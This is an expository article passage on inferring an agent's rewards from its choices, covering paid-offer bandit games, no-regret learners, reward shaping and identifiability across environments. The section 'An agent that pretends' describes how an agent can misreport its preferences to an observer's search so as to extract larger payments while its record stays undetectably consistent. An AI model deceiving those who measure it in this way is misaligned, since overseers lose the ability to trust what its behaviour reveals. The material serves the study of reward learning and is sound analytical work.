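Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*, turn this into a method. Their agent knows its own rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. In each round, the observer offers a payment for one action, and the agent takes whichever action has the highest sum of reward and payment. (They call the observer the "principal", the economists' word for someone who pays another person to act.)

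The observer finds the gap by binary search, offering the midpoint of the remaining range each time. If the agent accepts, the gap is no larger than the offer, and if it refuses, the gap is no smaller.

| Offer | Agent's answer | Remaining range for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accepts | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Accepts | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | Accepts | 0 to 0.125 |
| 0.0625 | Refuses | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
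| 0.094 | Refuses | 0.094 to 0.125 |
| 0.109 | Refuses | 0.109 to 0.125 |
| 0.117 | Refuses | 0.117 to 0.125 |

Each further offer halves the range, so 20 offers would narrow it to about a millionth of a coin. The observer pays only when the agent accepts, so these seven offers cost 0.875 coins.

Each answer rules out some possible rewards, as an ordinary choice does, but here the observer sets the payment and so chooses which rewards an answer can rule out. The observer can also make two options nearly equal for the agent, a case that an ordinary record may lack. The payments measure the rewards in coins, so if all the agent's rewards doubled, it would switch at twice the payment. Like choice frequencies, though, the payments don't reveal a constant added to all the rewards.

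Scheid and colleagues want the gaps because their observer also earns something from the agent's actions and needs to know which ones are worth paying for. In their simulation, the agent's favourite action is worth 0.99 to the agent but only 0.24 to the observer. Another action is worth 0.73 to the agent and 0.88 to the observer. A payment of just over 0.26 makes the agent choose this second action and leaves the observer with almost 0.62, the most it can get. With five actions and 10,000 rounds, the search takes 14 offers per action, or 70 rounds. Over 100 runs, the observer did almost as well as one that knew the agent's rewards from the start.

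When options share features and the choice set changes from round to round, the agent's favourite option changes too, so the observer may not know which option a payment must outweigh. Scheid and colleagues solve this by offering payments on two options at once. In their setting, no option can be worth over 2 more to the agent than another. If the observer offers 3 for the first option and 3 plus a further amount p for the second, the agent will take one of those two. It takes the first only if that option is worth at least p more to it than the second. These choices can reveal the length of the weight vector as well as its direction.

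This is expensive, and the observer can compare only options that happen to be available. Scheid and colleagues prove that the observer needs at most 192 · d · ln(dT) such rounds for d features and T rounds. With ten features, this limit is about 3% of a record of a million rounds, but for a record of 10,000 it is about 22,000 rounds, so it guarantees nothing. They didn't test this version because the calculations are difficult.

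*Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) uses random payments instead. In one example, a clinic pays patients to take statins. The clinic sees which of four levels of adherence a patient chooses each week, but not how the patient weighs better health against side effects. It sometimes offers a random payment for each level, and keeps every set of rewards that would explain all the patient's choices. Since only the differences between rewards affect those choices, it sets the reward of one level to zero.

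Dogan and colleagues prove that if a set of rewards is wrong by β, each random menu of payments rules it out with probability at least a constant times β². The constant shrinks exponentially as the number of actions grows. Random offers are also less efficient than a search. By a rough calculation, it takes about 255 random offers between 0 and 1 to narrow down one gap as much as seven well-chosen ones.

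### An agent that pretends

Both methods assume that the agent always takes the best offer of the moment. An agent that knows how the search works can do better by lying. Suppose the agent with a gap of 0.12 behaves as if its gap were 0.4. In order, it accepts 0.5, refuses 0.25 and 0.375, accepts 0.4375 and 0.40625, and refuses the last two offers.

After seven offers, the observer is confident that the gap is between 0.398 and 0.406. The agent has gained 0.98 coins from the payments it accepted, after subtracting 0.12 for each time it took the worse action. An honest agent would have gained 0.52. If the observer keeps paying for this action, the agent will gain about 0.28 coins more per round than an honest agent would.

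Dogan and colleagues give an example in which lying also changes which action seems best. There are three actions, worth 0, 4 and 3 to the agent and 1, 8 and 2 to the observer. The second is best for both, so the observer doesn't need to pay. But if the agent behaves as if the third action were worth 9.5, the observer will pay it about 5.5 to take the second. The agent's total rises from 4 to 9.5, and the observer's falls from 8 to 2.5. The observer also concludes that the agent prefers the third action by 5.5, when it actually prefers the second by 1.

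The observer can't detect the lie from the record, because the agent's choices fit the false rewards perfectly. Dogan and colleagues point out that the agent needs detailed knowledge of the observer's rewards and methods to gain the most from lying. Scheid and colleagues add that an agent who receives only one offer has no reason to lie, because refusing a good offer can't bring it a better one later. An observer who only wants to measure the rewards could also remove the motive to lie by drawing every offer at random and never using the answers to set later payments, though this is slower.

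### Agents that are still learning

If an agent is still learning its own rewards, the payment needed to change its choice measures its current estimates of those rewards. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) studies a learner that adds any payment offered for an option to the average reward it has received from that option, then picks the option with the highest total. The smallest payment that makes it take an option is therefore the gap between that option's average and the highest average.

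The casino player stuck on machine B tried A once and got nothing, so A's average is 0 and B's is about 0.5. If this player takes payments into account in the same way, it takes just over 0.5 coins to make them play A again, although A is better by 0.1. Playing A again may change their belief, since A's average rises to 0.5 if it pays a coin this time. With enough paid plays, the player will learn that A is better, like the person whose robot occasionally tried it, so the payments will have corrected the belief they were measuring.

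*When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) tries to recover the true rewards without knowing the learner's algorithm. Because the learner makes mistakes, there may be no rewards that fit all its choices, so the observer looks for those that fit best. Suppose the observer is considering rewards in which A is worth 0.12 more than B. If the learner took B when the payment for it was only 0.05, that choice fell short by 0.07. The observer adds up the shortfalls over the whole record and chooses the rewards with the smallest total.

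This works if the learner's mistakes become rare. Dogan and colleagues assume that, after an initial period, the learner's chance of choosing wrongly in round t is at most k√(ln 2t)/√t for some constant k. If k is 10, this limit drops below 100% only after about 730 rounds. They prove that one simple learning algorithm satisfies the assumption when the observer follows their method. The assumption is also plausible for other learners, because random payments rarely make two options almost equal, so a learner whose estimates are slightly wrong will still choose correctly from most menus.

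The observer has to experiment for much longer when the agent is still learning its rewards than when it knows them, because the observer can learn only from the agent's good choices, and a learning agent makes these late. Dogan and colleagues prove a bound on the observer's regret over T rounds of order T^(11/12), apart from a logarithmic factor and an arbitrarily small addition to the exponent. At that rate, halving the average regret per round takes about 4,000 times as many rounds. Their bound for an agent that knows its rewards is of order √(T log T), for which a little over four times as many rounds is enough.

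### Learning from any no-regret learner

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the learner's regret stays of order √T however the payments change, with no assumption about how often the learner errs. The learner sees each payment only after it has chosen, so it can respond only to past payments, which makes binary search fail.

Suppose the learner tracks how much each machine would have earned so far, including payments, and mostly plays the one with the higher total, as some standard algorithms do. Machine B is worth 0.12 coins less per play than A, and the observer pays 0.5 coins for each play of B for 100 rounds. B is then ahead by 100 × 0.38 = 38 coins. When the payments stop, A catches up by 0.12 coins per round, so the learner continues to favour B for about 317 more rounds. An observer who assumed that these choices reflected the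 machines' current rewards would conclude that the learner prefers B even without a payment.

Zhang and colleagues have the observer play against the learner instead. With two machines, the observer starts by paying one coin for playing either. After each round, it slightly lowers the payment for the machine the learner played and raises the other by the same amount. If A's reward is 0.12 higher than B's, the machines are equally good when the observer pays 0.94 for A and 1.06 for B. The payments may keep swinging around these values, but their averages approach them, so the difference between the averages approaches the reward gap.

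To see why, suppose the average payment for B is too high by e. A learner that always played B would have earned e more per round than it could at the balancing payments. The actual learner has low regret, so it must have earned nearly as much. But the observer's adjustments are a no-regret method for keeping the learner's earnings low, so the learner can't have earned much more than it would have at the balancing payments. So e is at most the sum of the two average regrets. The same argument applies if the payment for A is too high.

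If the learner's regret is at most √T and the observer's is at most 3√T, the error in the gap is at most 8/√T. This bound is 0.08 after 10,000 rounds and falls to 0.01 after 640,000, with a payment of about one coin in each round. Seven offers were enough for an honest agent that knew its rewards. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the 1/√T rate, because a learner allowed this much regret can behave as if its rewards were slightly different.

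The method extends to several learners whose rewards depend on each other's actions. To measure one player's rewards, the observer tells each of the other players which action to take and pays each one 2 coins for obeying. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, obeying is always worthwhile. With three players and four actions each, every player faces 16 combinations of the others' actions, so the observer has 48 sets of rewards to measure. The observer also gives a special signal to the player being measured, so that this player's earlier gains and losses don't affect the result.

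The observer learns only how much a player's own actions matter to that player. If a neighbour's loud music makes someone miserable whatever they do, that person's choices won't show it. Zhang and colleagues note that the observer doesn't need this missing information to predict which outcomes are stable, or to steer the players towards an outcome the observer prefers. The observer would need it to judge which outcome is best for the players.

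### The same choices for different reasons

When actions affect what happens next, two agents can make the same choices for different reasons. Suppose Ann and Ben each decide once a year whether to live in the country or the city. Both value a reward next year at 90% of the same reward this year. Their rewards are as follows.

| | Stay in the country | Move to the city | Stay in the city | Move to the country |
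|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Ben | 0 | 8.5 | 0 | −10.5 |

Ann enjoys living in the city and finds moving a nuisance. Ben gets nothing from living in the city, but loves moving there and would hate to leave.

For Ann, living in the city forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If she is in the country, moving now is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5 and waiting a year is worth 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65, so she prefers moving by 0.85. For Ben, moving now is also worth 8.5 and waiting a year 7.65, so he has the same preference. Once in the city, both prefer staying by 2.85. Even if they chose at random, with actions that have better long-term prospects being more likely, Ann would choose each action as often as Ben.

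Ben's rewards are Ann's after *potential-based shaping*. This means choosing a number Φ(s) for each state s and adding

γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step, where γ is the weight on next year's rewards. Here Φ is 0 for the country and 10 for the city, which adds 9 for moving to the city, −1 for staying there and −10 for leaving. Over a lifetime, each year's first term cancels the next year's second term, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. As Cao and colleagues recall, Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never changes the best policies, whatever the effects of the actions.

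Payments don't distinguish Ann from Ben. If offered money to stay in the country for one more year, both would accept at 0.85. Shaping changes the total by the same amount with or without the payment, so the observer measures a difference in long-term value but not the rewards behind it.

### What one environment leaves open

Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much freedom remains. They assume that the agent chooses at random in the way just described, and that the observer knows its choice probabilities π, how random its choices are, how actions change the state, and γ. The observer can then pick any number v(s) for each state and treat it as the agent's long-term value there. Exactly one reward function gives those values and the observed choices:

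r(s, a) = λ · ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the possible next states).

Here λ measures how random the choices are, and equals 1/β for a Boltzmann policy. As with the diner's shares, the probabilities in each state leave one number free, so Ann's problem has two states and so two free numbers. One is a constant added to every reward, and the other is the difference between Ann and Ben.

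Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in effect gives every state the same long-term value. Cao and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming the agent is short-sighted. An observer who assumed this about Ann would think that moving gives her an immediate benefit of 0.85, when it actually gives her an immediate loss of 0.5.

### Adding a second environment

An observer can remove this freedom by watching how the choices change when the agent cares more or less about the future. The table shows how much Ann and Ben would prefer moving to the city over staying in the country.

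| Weight on next year's rewards | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 89% | 0.835 | 0.935 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 30% | −0.07 | 5.95 |

At 50%, both still move, but someone who could estimate these preferences from how often they chose each action would see a large difference. An observer who saw only their best actions would need a lower weight to see a difference, such as 30%, where Ann stays in the country and Ben still moves.

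Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two agents have the same rewards but different discount rates, or act in environments where actions have different effects. Their choices determine the rewards up to a constant if the two problems are *value-distinguishing*, which roughly means that the only shaping that fits both problems is adding a constant. The observer has to assume that the agents share the same rewards, but can partly check this, because if no reward function explains both sets of choices, the assumption or the model of the agents is wrong.

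A second discount rate doesn't help if actions never affect the next state, as in a contextual bandit. The agent then makes the same choices however much it values future rewards. The observer can compare options only within the same situation, just as a language model's responses can be compared only within the same prompt.

The two problems must also be different enough. An error of 0.01 in the measured preference changes the inferred value of Φ for the city by 1 when the weights are 90% and 89%, but by only 0.025 when they are 90% and 50%. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity, since an observer always has to estimate choice probabilities from a limited record.

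A deadline can take the place of a second environment. If Ann is in the country for her last decision, she stays, because moving would cost 0.5 and leave her no time in the city. If she has one more decision after this one, she moves. Her last decisions reveal her immediate preferences, and her earlier ones reveal how much she values being in each place. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues, prove that observing an agent with a deadline can determine its rewards up to a constant in a single environment, if the rewards don't change over time and the observer knows the value of each final state. If each action has only one possible outcome, the agent can stay where it starts, and every other state is at most d moves from the start, then d + 1 decisions are enough, which means two for Ann. But the observer has to watch many attempts, because each one shows only one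 choice at each distance from the deadline.

### Many tasks and several experts

Amin and colleagues combine known rewards with new environments. They study a person who has the same private rewards in every task, plus a known reward for the task itself. A driver, for example, may care about being courteous to pedestrians and other vehicles whether parking or getting to work.

If the observer can design the tasks, it can measure the person's private reward in every state at the same time. In each state, the person can either stay forever or leave for a reference state where the total reward is zero. The observer adds a known task reward to each state and sees where the person stays. If the person stays in a state, its private and task rewards add up to at least zero. The observer then adjusts each state's task reward and repeats the experiment, running a separate binary search for each state.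 If the private rewards lie between −1 and 1, eight demonstrations narrow each of them to a range of 0.008, even with a thousand states.

This is faster than measuring the actions one by one because each demonstration shows what the person would do in every state. But it would be hard to do with a real person, who would have to decide how to act in artificial worlds where they could stay in one state forever.

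An observer usually cannot choose the agent's tasks. Amin and colleagues consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them and a machine proposes a policy for each one. The machine makes a mistake when its policy is more than ε worse than the person's own, and the person then demonstrates their own. The machine makes at most on the order of d² · log(d/ε) mistakes, where d is the number of unknown rewards or weights. It may still never identify the rewards. For example, if the same task keeps coming up, it can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, as an observer of one repeated decision can.

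More recent papers have studied how many experts an observer needs, and how different the experts must be. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test of whether a set of experts determines the rewards up to a constant. The test uses the rank of a matrix built from the experts' environments and discount rates. The paper also gives conditions under which the observer can find the best policy for a new environment without identifying the rewards.

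A test of this kind gives a yes or no answer, so it would pass discount rates of 89% and 90% just as it would pass 50% and 90%. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that a rank test is not enough when the observer has only a limited number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose measuring how much the environments differ using the angles between certain spaces of shaping terms. If two experts' environments differ enough, the inferred rewards also work in other environments. With only one expert, they can guarantee this only for small changes to the environment.

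### Predicting an agent somewhere new

Rewards that lead to the same observed choices can lead to opposite choices when the effects of the actions change. Suppose a flood closes the road, so that anyone who sets off for the city ends up back in the country. An observer who had inferred Ann's rewards would advise staying, because setting off reduces the reward by 0.5 and achieves nothing, while one who had inferred Ben's would advise setting off every year, for a reward of 8.5 each time.

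This advice assumes that the 8.5 is a reward for setting off. If most of it is a reward for arriving, that part disappears when the road is closed, and Ben should also stay. The proof that shaping is harmless in every environment relies on treating the shaping terms as rewards for reaching a state. But while the road was open, everyone who set off arrived, so the observer can't tell which of the two earned the reward.

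Chance causes a similar problem. Suppose a gamble leads to outcome X half the time and outcome Y the other half, and an agent prefers it to a certain reward of 0.9. Its rewards could be 2 for X and 0 for Y, or 0 for X and 2 for Y, since both average 1. If the environment changes so that the gamble always leads to X, an agent with the first set of rewards should still take it, and an agent with the second should refuse. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that this ambiguity remains however much of the agent's behaviour the observer sees in the original environment, and that it can make the inferred rewards misleading when the probabilities change.

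Knowing an agent's rewards isn't enough to predict fully what it will do in a new environment, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. If Ann hasn't heard that the flood has closed the road, she will set off for the city. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, which an observer has to infer from its behaviour. Several models may explain the same behaviour but lead to different choices in a new environment. The paper derives bounds on what the agent might do there, which limit how well anyone can predict it from its past behaviour alone. To narrow these bounds, an observer needs other evidence about the agent's beliefs.
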